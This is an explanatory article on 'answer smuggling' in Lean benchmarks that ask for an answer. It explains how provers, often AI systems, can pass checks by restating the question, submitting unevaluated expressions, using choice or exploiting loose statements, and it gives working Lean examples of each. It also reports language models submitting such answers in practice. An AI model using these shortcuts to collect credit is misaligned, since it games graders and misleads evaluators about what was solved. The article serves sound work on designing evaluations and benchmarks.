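# Answer smuggling in formal problems where the prover must supply the answer

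## Problems that ask for a value and how they are written in Lean

Answer smuggling is a shortcut in computer-checked mathematics. A solver, usually an AI system, faces a problem that asks for an answer, hands back the question in place of the answer, and gets credit for it. Take the exercise "find all real x with x² = 4", whose expected answer is the set {2, −2}. In Lean, a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer checks, an author can pose it like this:

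```lean
def answer : Set ℝ := sorry

theorem result : {x : ℝ | x ^ 2 = 4} = answer := by
  sorry
```

The word `sorry` marks a missing piece. In place of the first `sorry` the solver writes a set of real numbers, and in place of the second a proof that this set equals the set of all x with x² = 4. Someone who has done the exercise writes {2, −2} and proves the equality, for instance by factoring x² − 4 into (x − 2)(x + 2). But Lean also accepts this:

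```lean
def answer : Set ℝ := {x | x ^ 2 = 4}

theorem result : {x : ℝ | x ^ 2 = 4} = answer := by
  rfl
```

The command `rfl` proves an equality whose two sides coincide once Lean unfolds the definitions and computes. Here, a single unfolding turns both sides into the set of x with x² = 4, so the proof is valid. But the answer only restates the problem and doesn't identify the solutions as 2 and −2. A grading script that only tests whether the file passes would give it full marks, even though an examiner would give it none.

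### What Lean certifies

A formal statement is a mathematical claim in Lean's notation, with every object and condition spelled out. Most of the objects (real numbers, sets, permutations) come from Mathlib, Lean's main library. A proof usually consists of tactics, which are commands such as `rfl` that carry out one step or search for a proof automatically. Lean assembles a complete low-level proof from the tactics and passes it to the kernel, which *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes as a program with the minimum machinery needed to build and check expressions of Lean's logic. Because the kernel checks whatever the tactics produce, an accidental bug in a tactic does not cause Lean to accept a false theorem.

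An author can write `sorry` in place of a proof or the value of a definition, and Lean will still process the file, with a warning. `sorry` relies on an axiom named `sorryAx`, an unjustified assumption that, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Axioms*, does not belong in a finished proof. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including those that enter through other results, so a leftover `sorry` is easy to find. A finished proof normally uses at most three standard axioms. The trick with x² = 4 also passes this test, because it fills in both the value and the proof.

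The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means. The kernel checks only whether the proof is valid. Even the strictest procedure on that page, which rebuilds a submission in a sandbox and compares its theorem with a trusted copy, depends on a person having got the trusted copy right.

For an ordinary theorem, that person can read the statement once, before anyone attempts a proof. If the statement has a blank, part of its meaning is missing until the prover submits an answer. The kernel checks the submitted answer only for its type. In the exercise above, the answer has to be a set of real numbers, and {x | x² = 4} is one.

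### One problem in two forms

Some competition problems ask the contestant to prove a claim. Others, often called "determine" problems, ask for a number, a set, a function or a yes-or-no answer, together with a proof that it is right. Tsoukalas, Lee and colleagues (2024) report in *PutnamBench* that roughly 60% of problems in the Putnam competition for North American undergraduates are of this second kind. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), all five problems outside geometry were too, as Myers noted in *IMO 2025 problem statements* (2025). A "determine" problem does not state the claim to be proved, so it does not translate directly into a theorem, and whoever formalizes it has to decide how to handle the answer.

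A typical case is `brualdi_ch6_11`, an exercise from Richard Brualdi's textbook that appears in CombiBench, a collection of 100 combinatorics problems in Lean. The task is to find the number of permutations of {1, ..., 8} in which no even number is in its natural place, meaning that 2 is not second, 4 is not fourth, and so on.

Inclusion and exclusion gives the count. There are 8! = 40320 permutations in all. For each of the four even numbers, 7! = 5040 permutations keep it in place, which makes 20160 to subtract. That removes twice every permutation that keeps two even numbers in place, so the six pairs, with 6! = 720 permutations each, bring back 4320. The four triples, at 5! = 120 each, take away 480, and the 4! = 24 permutations that keep all four even numbers in place go back in:

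40320 − 20160 + 4320 − 480 + 24 = 24024

With the answer given, a compact Lean version of the problem reads:

```lean
theorem brualdi_ch6_11 :
    Set.ncard {σ : Equiv.Perm (Finset.Icc (1 : ℕ) 8) |
      ∀ i : Finset.Icc (1 : ℕ) 8, Even i.val → σ i ≠ i} = 24024 := by
  sorry
```

`Equiv.Perm` is Mathlib's type of permutations, here of the whole numbers from 1 to 8, and `Set.ncard` counts the elements of a set. The condition says that σ moves every even i. One `sorry` remains, for the proof. With the answer left open, the number moves out of the theorem into a definition of its own:

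```lean
abbrev brualdi_ch6_11_solution : ℕ := sorry

theorem brualdi_ch6_11 :
    Set.ncard {σ : Equiv.Perm (Finset.Icc (1 : ℕ) 8) |
      ∀ i : Finset.Icc (1 : ℕ) 8, Even i.val → σ i ≠ i} =
      brualdi_ch6_11_solution := by
  sorry
```

The blank definition is the answer slot. (`abbrev` works like `def`, except that tactics unfold the definition more readily.) The solver has to fill the slot with a natural number and then prove the theorem for that number. If the solver fills in a wrong number, such as 24023, the theorem is false and the solver will not find a proof. The format is attractive because a correct proof guarantees a correct answer when the answer is in plain digits and the statement is right.

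### Why authors leave the answer open

Writing the answer into the statement is simpler, and it was the usual practice for years. Zheng, Han and Polu (2021), in *MiniF2F*, did this for the "find all" problems in their benchmark of 488 competition and textbook problems, and conceded that it makes the task "at times, a much easier exercise". They expected this to cause problems later, when people would want to compare machines with human contestants. For multiple-choice questions, they wrote only the correct option into the statement. They also suggested a fairer method, which would give the prover a separate statement for each option and award credit only for proving the correct one.

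How much the given answer helps depends on the problem. In *comparing formal proofs of aime_1984_p1*, betaveros analyzes a 2022 machine proof of a miniF2F problem. An arithmetic progression has common difference 1 and its first 98 terms add up to 137, and the goal is to find the sum of the terms with even index. The formal statement includes the answer, 93. The model's proof expands both sums term by term, then uses an arithmetic tactic to show that 49a₀ + 2450 = 93 follows from 98a₀ + 4851 = 137. The model never had to produce the number 93, but a contestant who had got that far could find it in one more line, so the given answer saved little work.

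Being given the answer saves the prover more work in Putnam 2008 B5, an example from Tsoukalas and colleagues. The problem asks for all continuously differentiable functions f on the real numbers such that, for every rational q, f(q) is rational and has the same denominator as q. The answer consists of the functions x + n and −x + n for integers n. A prover that receives this list can aim from the start to show that f has slope 1 or −1. Tsoukalas and colleagues argue that finding the answer can be most of the difficulty of such a problem.

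People who work with Lean disagreed at first about whether to give the prover the answer. The question came up in 2019 in connection with the IMO Grand Challenge, a proposal to build an AI that receives problems and returns proofs in formal language and wins a gold medal at the IMO. In the forum thread *How to help?* (Rute, 2019), the mathematician Floris van Doorn suggested giving away the solution set, arguing that finding it is not the hard part. Patrick Massot objected that even the easy first problem of IMO 2019 becomes much easier with the solution set. Van Doorn then agreed that the answer is a useful hint about which proof approaches are likely to work.

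The hint may be worth less to current AI systems. *Discover and Prove* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models answer more than 80% of problems correctly, while formal provers complete proofs for fewer than 10% of the same problems. The remaining argument is fidelity, since contestants get no such hint and a machine being compared with them should not get one either.

A theorem that includes the answer can also be weaker than the original problem in a way that is easy to miss. Liu and colleagues point to miniF2F's version of the second problem of IMO 1962, which asks for all real x that satisfy an inequality. The formal statement says only that any such x lies within certain bounds. It omits the other half of the problem, which is to show that every number within those bounds satisfies the inequality. When the solver has to supply the solution set and prove it equal to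 the set in the question, the proof must cover both halves.

### How the placeholder format developed

The trick dates from the beginning of the format. Daniel Selsam, who started the IMO Grand Challenge, wrote a design note on "determine" problems in September 2019 and reposted it a year later as *Determine*, under the user name dselsam (2020). He used the first problem of IMO 2019 as an example: find all functions f from the integers to the integers with f(2a) + 2f(b) = f(f(a + b)) for all a and b. In the most direct formal version, the solver supplies a set of functions and proves that a function is in the set exactly when it satisfies the equation. Selsam supplied "the set of functions that satisfy the equation", so the proof needed only the fact that every statement is equivalent to itself. He called this a "degenerate solution". He tried several restrictions on the kind of answer a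 solver may give, found none that worked for all problems, and proposed that people inspect the answers but not the proofs.

In the discussion of the note, Johan Commelin blamed the original problem for being badly specified. He said that university students in Germany use an informal version of the same trick on exam questions of this sort and argue about the marks, though he granted that the most colorful of these stories were probably folklore. Selsam replied that distinguishing acceptable from unacceptable answers could be part of the challenge. A year later, in the thread Lacker (2020) had opened as *Current status?*, somebody asked how to state such problems, and Commelin answered that the discussion had produced nothing satisfactory so far.

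MiniF2F avoided the issue in 2021 by writing the answers into the problem statements. *Compfiles*, a catalogue of olympiad problems with solutions in Lean 4, keeps each answer as a separate item labelled `determine`. One program replaces these items with `sorry` to produce a problem file without the answers. Another checks a submission and prints the submitted answer so that a person can judge it. For the second problem of IMO 2022, for example, it prints the set containing only the function 1/x.

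PutnamBench brought the separate definition to a large benchmark in 2024. PutnamBench calls this "factoring out" the solution, and it allows the same file to be used for two tasks: finding the answer and proving it, or taking the correct answer from the benchmark and only proving it. The leaderboard section for the first task was still empty in July 2025, as a newcomer remarked in the thread on the IMO 2025 statements.

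At the start of 2025, Joseph Myers, who has chaired the committee that selects problems for the IMO, published rules for stating olympiad problems. His *IMO Lean formalization conventions* require every "determine" problem to have a definition named `answer`, which the solver must fill with something a human reviewer accepts as a genuine answer. When Myers (2025) announced the rules in *Suggested formalization conventions*, Eric Wieser proposed a variant that makes the answer a parameter of the question, so that an author could state that two formal versions of a problem are equivalent without committing to any answer. Myers thought the variant would make some statements less like ordinary Lean.

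*CombiBench* (Junqi Liu, 2025) followed in April 2025 with two sets of files, one with the answers and one without, as in PutnamBench. Its scoring method checks the submitted answer as well as the proof. *The formal-imo benchmark*, Google DeepMind's collection of IMO problems, puts the correct answer in the statement instead of leaving a blank, and marks the part a contestant would have to guess.

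The counts below come from Liu and colleagues. They also rewrote miniF2F's test problems and those of FIMO, a set based on IMO shortlists, to leave the answers open.

| Benchmark | Year | Problems | Problems that ask for an answer | Original treatment of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F (test half) | 2021 | 244 | 194 | written in |
| FIMO | 2023 | 149 | 70 | written in |
| PutnamBench | 2024 | 660 | 340 | separate definition |
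| CombiBench | 2025 | 100 | 45 | separate definition |

### Competing names

The two ways of posing a problem have several names. Lean users often call it "easy mode" when the statement contains the answer and "hard mode" when the solver has to find it, and Liu and colleagues adopted both terms. PutnamBench's leaderboard uses "with answer" and "no answer". CombiBench uses "with solution" and "without solution", which can mislead because "solution" there means the final value, not the proof. Jason Rute, who follows the field closely, asked on the day of the announcement whether he had understood the two labels correctly.

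In the discussion under Liu's announcement, Myers objected to the term "hard mode". He argued that the opposite of easy mode should be called "standard mode", because it requires an AI to find an answer and prove it correct, exactly as the competition requires of a person. A score on problems with the answers written in looks like the normal score if the alternative is called "hard mode", but like a score with help if it is called "standard mode". "Answer given" and "answer left open" are neutral descriptions of the files.

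The shortcut has no standard name. Selsam wrote of degenerate solutions, and Myers writes of answers that merely restate the problem. The newer term "answer smuggling" covers such restatements as well as wrong or empty values that a loosely written statement allows.

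## How an answer passes the proof checker without solving the problem

An answer that only restates the problem is correct. The set of all x with x² = 4 is the solution set of x² = 4, so Lean accepts the proof. Lean can also accept a wrong answer, but only when the formal statement is weaker than the original problem, and an author can fix that by strengthening the statement. Strengthening it cannot rule out restated answers, because they are correct by the logic of equality and don't depend on a gap in Lean.

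### A set slot filled with the question's own condition

Restating works for every "find all" question because Mathlib defines a set of real numbers as a function that takes a real number and returns a proposition, the claim that the number belongs to the set. The condition in a "find all" question is already such a function, so a solver can turn any condition into a set by putting curly brackets around it. Membership in that set then unfolds to the condition.

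The shortcut does not depend on a separate definition for the answer. Hirtz, Jafarrahmani and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, describe a format in which the theorem claims that an answer exists and the solver supplies it inside the proof. Their example asks for the real solutions of x² − 4 = 0:

```lean
theorem roots : ∃ S : Set ℝ, ∀ x : ℝ, x ∈ S ↔ x ^ 2 - 4 = 0 :=
  ⟨{x : ℝ | x ^ 2 - 4 = 0}, fun _ => Iff.rfl⟩
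```

The theorem claims that there is a set S such that a real number x belongs to S exactly when x² − 4 = 0. If the solver offers the set of x with x² − 4 = 0, both sides of the equivalence are the same proposition, so `Iff.rfl` proves the theorem without any algebra. A harder question doesn't need a longer proof. Another question in *SAGE* asks for all pairs of integers with x³ + y³ = (x + y)², and a solver could answer it with the same line after changing the equation. Hirtz and colleagues call this the "Triviality Trap".

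### A number slot filled with an unevaluated expression

A number slot has no room for a condition, but it does have room for an expression that names the right number without working it out. In the problem about permutations of {1, ..., 8} that move every even number, the solver can copy the left side of the theorem into the slot:

```lean
noncomputable abbrev brualdi_ch6_11_solution : ℕ :=
  Set.ncard {σ : Equiv.Perm (Finset.Icc (1 : ℕ) 8) |
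    ∀ i : Finset.Icc (1 : ℕ) 8, Even i.val → σ i ≠ i}
```

After that, `rfl` proves the theorem, and the inclusion-exclusion sum that leads to 24024 never appears. The keyword `noncomputable` marks a definition that names an object without giving a way to compute it. Lean requires the keyword here because `Set.ncard` applies to every set, including sets whose elements no program can list.

The version that Liu prints for CombiBench requires slightly more work from the solver. It introduces a finite set `sols`, assumes that a permutation belongs to `sols` exactly when it moves every even number, and states that the size of `sols` equals the answer. The solver cannot copy that expression into the answer slot, because the slot comes before the theorem that introduces `sols`. Instead, the solver can filter the finite set of all permutations by the condition, submit the size of the result, and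 prove that the filtered set has the same elements as `sols`, all in a few lines and without counting any permutations.

Questions about a smallest value can leave the prover real work to do. In *Formally Solving Answer-Construction Problems in Lean*, Sun, Tang and colleagues (2026) use Problem 8 of the 2026 AIME II as an example. The AIME II is an American high school competition whose answers are whole numbers. In the problem, an isosceles triangle ABC has AB = BC, and I is the center of its inscribed circle. The perimeters of ABC and AIC are in the ratio 125 : 6, and both triangles have whole-number side lengths. The problem asks for the smallest possible value of AB, which is 245.

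In the formal version, x stands for AB, y for AC and z for AI, and `Property` is the set of possible values of x. The theorem states that the answer is the least element of this set, which means that it belongs to the set and that no element is smaller. Lean accepts 245, and it also accepts `sInf Property`, the infimum of the set. A solver could prove the second answer like this:

```lean
def Property : Set ℕ := {x | ∃ y z : ℕ,
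  0 < x ∧ 0 < y ∧ 0 < z ∧ y < 2 * x ∧
  z ^ 2 * (2 * x + y) = x * y ^ 2 ∧
  6 * (2 * x + y) = 125 * (y + 2 * z)}

theorem aimeii_p8 : IsLeast Property (sInf Property) := by
  have h : Property.Nonempty := ⟨490, 20, 14, by norm_num⟩
  exact ⟨Nat.sInf_mem h, fun _ hx => Nat.sInf_le hx⟩
```

The line that starts with `have` contains the only mathematics specific to the problem. The solver has to show that at least one suitable triangle exists, because Mathlib sets the infimum of an empty set of natural numbers to 0, which is not an element of that set. The triangle with sides 490, 490 and 20 works, with AI = 14, although it is twice as large as the smallest one. A solver who answers 245 also has to prove that nothing smaller works. A solver who gives the restating answer can skip that proof and doesn't need to know the number, but still has to find a triangle by search or algebra.

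For limits, too, the amount of work a smuggled answer avoids depends on how the author states the theorem. *Beyond Theorem Proving* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) points out that "the limit of 2/n" is a valid answer to the problem "calculate the limit of 2/n", although a person would want 0. If the theorem states that Mathlib's limit expression equals the answer, `rfl` is enough to prove it. If it states that the sequence 2/n converges to the answer, the solver also has to prove that the sequence converges. The natural way to do that is to prove that it converges to 0, which means finding the expected answer.

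### A yes-or-no slot filled with the question

For a yes-or-no question, the slot can hold a proposition, which the author expects to be `True` or `False`. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of mathematical problems in Lean, used this form in its first benchmark release. But any proposition fits the slot, including the one in the question. Take the question whether some integer n satisfies n² + 1 = 0:

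```lean
def answer : Prop := ∃ n : ℤ, n ^ 2 + 1 = 0

theorem result : answer ↔ ∃ n : ℤ, n ^ 2 + 1 = 0 := Iff.rfl
```

The expected answer is `False`, because the square of an integer is never negative. The proof above does not use that fact, and a reader of the file does not learn whether the answer is yes or no. *Lean-GAP* (2026), a dataset of graduate algebra problems in Lean, lists the same weakness among the defects of machine-written statements, under the name "answer-as-free-parameter".

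The shortcut also works on "find all" questions if the format turns them into propositions. In one of the two formats in *Beyond Theorem Proving*, the solver has to supply a proposition equivalent to the condition in the question. For x² − 1 = 0, the answer should be "x = 1 or x = −1". As Liu, Zheng and colleagues note, the solver can instead supply the condition itself, "x² − 1 = 0", and prove a tautology.

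An author might try to avoid the slot by stating that such an integer either exists or does not, in the hope that the proof will show which. Hirtz and colleagues give the one-line proof that defeats this:

```lean
theorem polar :
    (∃ n : ℤ, n ^ 2 + 1 = 0) ∨ ¬ (∃ n : ℤ, n ^ 2 + 1 = 0) :=
  Classical.em _
```

`Classical.em` is the law of excluded middle, by which every proposition is either true or false. It proves the whole "or" statement without proving either side. The same line would work for any yes-or-no question in mathematics, even if nobody knows the answer. If the author instead commits to the wrong side in advance, the theorem is false and nobody can prove it.

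### An answer taken from an existence proof

Some problems ask for one example of something, and a solver can prove that an example exists without producing one. Lean's axiom of choice then supplies a name for it. Suppose the task is to find a prime number of at least 10¹⁰⁰:

```lean
noncomputable def answer : ℕ :=
  Classical.choose (Nat.exists_infinite_primes (10 ^ 100))

theorem result : 10 ^ 100 ≤ answer ∧ Nat.Prime answer :=
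  Classical.choose_spec (Nat.exists_infinite_primes (10 ^ 100))
```

`Nat.exists_infinite_primes` is Euclid's theorem that there are primes beyond every bound. `Classical.choose` takes a proof that something with a given property exists and returns an object with that property, and `Classical.choose_spec` proves that the object has it. The answer is just "some prime of at least 10¹⁰⁰". A genuine answer would be a number such as 10¹⁰⁰ + 267, with a proof that it is prime. The trick does not show up in an axiom report, because choice is one of Lean's three standard axioms and ordinary proofs about real numbers use it constantly.

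*Beyond Theorem Proving* tries to prevent existence proofs that contain no answer. Each problem starts with a step that splits the existence claim into a blank for the answer and a goal to prove about whatever the solver puts there. Liu, Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that a solver can still prove the existence claim separately and then fill the blank using the axiom of choice.

Choice also limits how much work any answer slot can enforce. Whatever the theorem requires of the answer, the solver needs to prove only that something meets the requirement. How much that saves depends on the form of the theorem:

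| What the theorem states about the answer | Restating answer | What the solver still has to prove |
|---|---|---|
| It equals the set of x with property P | The set of x with property P | Nothing |
| It equals the number of elements of S | The number of elements of S | Nothing |
| It is the least element of S, a set of natural numbers | The infimum of S | S has an element |
| It is the greatest element of S, a set of natural numbers | The supremum of S | S has an element and an upper bound |
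| It is the least element of S, a set of real numbers | The infimum of S | S has a least element |
| A given sequence converges to it | The limit of the sequence | The sequence converges |
| It has property P | An object obtained by choice | Something has property P |

The shortcut saves no work if the only practical way to prove that an answer exists is to produce it. For example, most people would show that x² − 2x + 1 has a smallest value for real x by rewriting it as (x − 1)², which is 0 at x = 1 and never negative.

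### A condition simplified part of the way

A solver can also do some of the work and stop. In *Discover and Prove*, Liu and colleagues give a version of the second problem of IMO 1962 that asks for all real x with

√(√(3 − x) − √(x + 1)) > 1/2.

The reference answer is the interval [−1, 1 − √127/32). Squaring both sides removes the outer root and leaves √(3 − x) − √(x + 1) > 1/4, for x between −1 and 3. A solver could submit the set of x that satisfy this simpler inequality and prove that it equals the original set. The proof would be valid, and a script that searches the answer slot for the original inequality would not flag the submission. But the solver would not have found 1 − √127/32, the value of x at which the difference of the two roots falls to 1/4.

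Language models produce answers like this in practice. Liu, Zheng and colleagues rejected one submission that gave a sum over three indices i, j and k for a problem whose reference answer is 17/21. The terms and the value match Problem B4 of the 2015 Putnam competition, which asks for the sum of 2ᵃ/(3ᵇ5ᶜ) over all whole numbers a, b and c that are the side lengths of a triangle. The paper describes the submission as constructed directly from the problem. That is a little harsh, because the submission uses a substitution to replace the triangle condition with three free indices, which leaves only geometric series to add up.

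Each line of an ordinary solution to an equation or inequality describes the same set as the line before, so a solver can stop at any line and still have a provable answer.

### Statements that let wrong answers through

A wrong answer passes when the theorem does not cover every value that the slot can hold. In CombiBench's problem `bxmo_2017_p2`, Alice and Bob play a game on n islands, two of which have a factory. They take turns building bridges, and whoever connects the two factories loses. The problem is to determine, for each n ≥ 2, who has a winning strategy.

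In the version that Liu prints, the answer assigns to each n a value of type `Fin 2`, whose only elements are 0 and 1. The theorem consists of two implications. If the value is 0, Alice has a winning strategy, and if it is 1, Bob has one. Since the value is always 0 or 1, one of the implications always has to be proved on its merits. An author who had used the natural numbers as the type would have let this through:

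```lean
def winner : ℕ → ℕ := fun _ => 2

theorem result (AliceWins BobWins : ℕ → Prop) (n : ℕ) :
    (winner n = 0 → AliceWins n) ∧ (winner n = 1 → BobWins n) := by
  simp [winner]
```

The answer is 2 for every n, which corresponds to neither player. Both implications hold vacuously because their conditions are never met. The proof works for any two properties in place of `AliceWins` and `BobWins`, so it cannot depend on the rules of the game.

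`Fin 2` excludes the value 2 but still allows the restating answer "0 if Alice has a winning strategy, and 1 otherwise". With that answer, the solver would have to show that Bob has a winning strategy whenever Alice has none, which is a general fact about finite games without draws and requires no analysis of islands and bridges. The printed statement has a separate fault that blocks even this proof. It defines the outcome of the game with a `partial def`, which Lean can run but proofs cannot unfold, so nobody can prove anything specific about who wins, whatever the answer.

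When the answer is a set, a theorem that covers only one direction can be proved without solving the problem. If the theorem states only that every solution of x² = 4 belongs to the answer, the set of all real numbers passes. The empty set passes if the theorem states only that every element of the answer is a solution.

The order of the quantifiers matters as well. One template in *Beyond Theorem Proving* renders "solve x² − 1 = 0" as the claim that for every real x there is a set a such that x belongs to a exactly when x² − 1 = 0. Because x comes first, the set may depend on x:

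```lean
example : ∀ x : ℝ, ∃ a : Set ℝ, (x ∈ a ↔ x ^ 2 - 1 = 0) := by
  intro x
  exact ⟨{_y : ℝ | x ^ 2 - 1 = 0}, Iff.rfl⟩
```

This set contains every real number when x is 1 or −1 and is empty for any other x, so it is never {1, −1}. The author can prevent this by placing the answer slot before x is introduced, as a separate definition does. *Formal Conjectures* cites problems with quantifier scope as one reason for abandoning its earlier yes-or-no form.

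Problems that ask for a smallest or largest value are easy to weaken by accident, because each combines two requirements. In the AIME problem, the answer must be a possible value of AB, and no smaller value may be possible. If the formal statement omits the second requirement, every multiple of 245 passes, including 490. If it omits the first, every number up to 245 passes, including 0. When a problem asks for a largest value, omitting the requirement that the value be possible lets any large enough number pass.

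Leaving out one of these requirements can be acceptable when the answer is given. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026), a paper on judging machine translations of problems into formal statements, includes rules for this case. Under these rules, "every value with the required properties is at least the answer" is a usual way to state a minimum, but showing only that the answer has the required properties is a fault. The bound may be enough for a reader who can see the number 245 in the statement, but when the prover must supply the number, infinitely many wrong real numbers also satisfy the bound.

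Liu, Zheng and colleagues met this difficulty when they converted miniF2F and PutnamBench problems into problems with open answers. Their example is the minimum of x² − 2x + 1, which is 0. With the answer given, a formal version may state only that the expression is never less than 0. Replacing the 0 with a slot produces a theorem that −1 also satisfies:

```lean
def answer : ℝ := -1

theorem result : ∀ x : ℝ, answer ≤ x ^ 2 - 2 * x + 1 := by
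  intro x
  unfold answer
  nlinarith [sq_nonneg (x - 1)]
```

To exclude −1, the theorem must also state that some x attains the value. Converting a benchmark therefore requires more than deleting the answers from the old statements.

Sometimes the missing condition is a number given in the problem. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a word problem about how many children share 12 candies if each gets 4. The formal version requires only that the answer divide 12. The correct answer, 3, passes because 12 = 3 · 4, but 6 also passes because 12 = 6 · 2. An answer of 5 fails because it does not divide 12.

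### Why a stricter theorem cannot exclude a restating answer

An author can tighten each of these loose statements so that only the correct value passes. But an answer that restates the problem still passes, because it equals that value.

Let s be the solved answer {2, −2} and let r be the restating answer, the set of x with x² = 4. These are the same set, and proving that they are the same is what it means to solve the exercise. Now suppose the author adds a condition C to the theorem, hoping that s satisfies it and r does not. Equal things have the same properties, so if C is true of s, it is true of r:

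```lean
example (α : Type) (C : α → Prop) (r s : α)
    (h : r = s) (hs : C s) : C r := by
  rw [h]
  exact hs
```

Here `h` is the equality, `hs` is the fact that s satisfies C, and `rw [h]` replaces r with s in the goal. The proof works for any C, so the author could require the answer to be finite, contain only integers or have exactly two elements, and the set of x with x² = 4 would satisfy all of these conditions.

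In *Beyond Theorem Proving*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues require the answer to a yes-or-no question to belong to the set {True, False} and to be equivalent to the proposition in the question. The first requirement excludes nothing, because in Lean every proposition equals either `True` or `False`, including one that nobody has decided. The question's own proposition therefore satisfies it by a standard theorem.

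An extra condition can still make the shortcut more laborious, since the solver has to prove it. For the permutation problem, the author could require a proof that the answer is below 50,000. But there are only 40,320 permutations in total, so a solver who submitted the unevaluated count could prove this without evaluating the count. The author could also demand the decimal digits in a second slot, but the solver could fill it with Mathlib's expression for the digits of the unevaluated count. To force the evaluation through a condition, the author would have to write the correct digits into the statement, which would give away the answer.

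The argument needs a small change if a problem has several correct answers. The prime that Lean obtains by choice need not equal 10¹⁰⁰ + 267 or any other prime the author has in mind, so the solver may have no equality to use. But if the author adds a condition, the solver can add it to the existence claim, prove that some prime meets both the old and new conditions, and apply choice to the new claim.

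The difference between r and s is how the solver wrote them. *Beyond Theorem Proving* explains this through three levels of equality. Two expressions are syntactically equal if they have the same structure, so x + 0 and x are not syntactically equal. They are definitionally equal if Lean can convert one into the other by unfolding and computing. They are propositionally equal if a proof of their equality exists. If two answers are propositionally equal, any theorem that holds for one also holds for the other, and a restating answer is propositionally equal to the reference answer. A comparison that accepts any proof of equality would therefore also credit the restating answer, once a strong enough prover had done the mathematics the solver skipped.

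A useful check has to test something other than whether the answer is true. It can inspect the answer's written form, as Sun and colleagues do with a list of permitted constants. It can examine how the solver computed the answer, for instance by requiring a definition that Lean can run. Or it can measure how hard it is to prove that the answer equals a known one, as Liu, Zheng and colleagues do by allowing only a few automatic tactics for that proof.

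### What counts as an answer to a human grader

Graders usually want an explicit answer or a closed form, which is a formula built from a fixed number of standard operations and functions. Neither term has an exact definition that covers all of mathematics. Liu, Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this, and call an answer correct if it satisfies the problem's conditions and giving it "aligns with human intuition". They also call the instruction "simplify" somewhat ill-defined. In their example, the expected answer for √(28x) · √(15x) · √(21x) is 42x√(5x), but returning the product unchanged would also give an equal expression.

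Whether an answer lists the elements of a set or describes them by a property does not always show whether the problem has been solved. Hirtz and colleagues say that the solver of a "find all" problem has to get from a description to a list. This works for x² = 4, but many correct answers are infinite and have no list. *Beyond Theorem Proving* rejects the set of x with x² − 5x + 6 > 0 as an unsolved answer to that inequality, but its reference answer, the set of x with x < 2 or x > 3, is also a description by a property. The difference between the two is one of degree, since a person can see at a glance which numbers satisfy x < 2 or x > 3 but would have to work it out for the quadratic inequality.

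The accepted form of an answer also varies by competition. Sun and colleagues permit only bare numbers for AIME problems. For the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament they also permit elementary arithmetic, and for the Putnam they add constants from university mathematics. These rules covered the known answers to all 75 of their other competition problems, but to only 301 of the 346 Putnam problems. The remaining 45, about one in eight, had complicated formats that needed manual fixes.

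Some answers are borderline. One question in *SAGE* asks for the remainder when 2²⁰²⁶ is divided by 1000. A solver could leave the answer as `2 ^ 2026 % 1000`. Lean can immediately evaluate this to 864, but a contest grader would still reject it because the calculation is the whole exercise. In other answers, the remaining arithmetic is incidental. For a problem about the digits of a large number, *Beyond Theorem Proving* shows a machine solution whose submitted answer is 100 · 1 + 10 · 2 + 9. The prover had found all three digits, and few people would withhold credit over the addition, although an AIME answer sheet would require the answer to be written as 129. The same paper rejects √180/2 as insufficiently simplified where the reference answer is 3√5.

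A finite sum may or may not count, depending on whether something shorter exists. The inclusion-exclusion solution to the permutation problem gives

8! − 4 · 7! + 6 · 6! − 4 · 5! + 4!.

This is a complete answer for many purposes, since getting 24024 from it takes only arithmetic. For {1, ..., 2m} with arbitrary m, a textbook would normally give the corresponding sum of m + 1 terms as the answer. But if a problem asks for the sum of the binomial coefficients in row n of Pascal's triangle, the grader expects 2ⁿ and gives no credit for repeating the sum.

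Naming a number as the root of a polynomial raises the same difficulty. "The positive root of x² − 4" is a poor substitute for 2. But the equation x⁵ − x − 1 = 0 has exactly one real solution, about 1.167, which cannot be written using only whole numbers, arithmetic and nth roots. "The real root of x⁵ − x − 1" is the best exact answer most graders could hope for, although it repeats the equation. √2 is also just a short name for the positive solution of x² = 2, and graders accept it because the symbol is standard.

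## Choosing the form of the statement and the type of the answer

Hirtz and colleagues, who study the automatic translation of problems into Lean, compare three ways to handle the answer in a formal statement. For "find the integer x with x + 5 = 0", they look like this:

```lean
-- the answer written in
theorem written_in : (-5 : ℤ) + 5 = 0 := by sorry

-- a placeholder definition
def answer : ℤ := sorry
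theorem placeholder : answer + 5 = 0 := by sorry

-- a claim that an answer exists
theorem existential : ∃ x : ℤ, x + 5 = 0 := by sorry
```

Writing the answer into the statement produces an ordinary theorem, which any prover can attempt without special software. But the author has to know the answer, and the prover only has to check it rather than find it. If the author gets the answer wrong, the theorem is false and no prover can succeed. Lin and colleagues use this form even for problems whose answer they don't know, by writing a separate statement for each candidate answer.

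A placeholder definition leaves the question open and requires no answer from the author, but the prover has to edit a definition. Provers such as Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and the openly available Goedel-Prover treat the file as read-only and search only for the proof after `by`. With the placeholder still in place, the theorem is about an unspecified integer and has no proof. Hirtz and colleagues therefore disqualify any translation that contains more than one `sorry`, an objection that concerns software more than logic. PutnamBench and CombiBench let the prover edit one named definition, which requires a program to check that the rest of the file is unchanged.

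A claim that an answer exists also leaves the question open. The prover supplies the answer inside the proof, so the file can stay read-only. This form is the most exposed to one-line shortcuts, and it makes even an honest answer hard to retrieve. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Propositions*, any two proofs of the same proposition are interchangeable, so no Lean function can extract the answer from an existence proof. The Lean Language Reference's *About* explains why, using the claim that some number is greater than 0. One proof might use 1 and another 2. Lean treats the two proofs as equal, so a function that extracted the number would imply that 1 = 2.

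A grader can still inspect the proof from outside Lean's logic. Sun and colleagues do this with a program that unfolds a finished proof until it reaches the step that pairs a value with its justification, then extracts the value. The program finds nothing if the proof has no such step at its root, which can happen when the prover argues by contradiction.

### Answers that the translator guesses

A program that translates problems from English often has no solution to work from, so any answer it writes into the statement is a guess. Hirtz and colleagues measured how often translators write in an answer, using 300 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of competition problems. Of these, 98.7% ask for an answer. The translators were given the problems without solutions, and a separate language model, Gemma4-31B, judged whether each Lean statement contained a concrete answer. Correct guesses counted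 too, because the translator was supposed to leave the question open.

| Translator | Statements containing a guessed answer |
|---|---|
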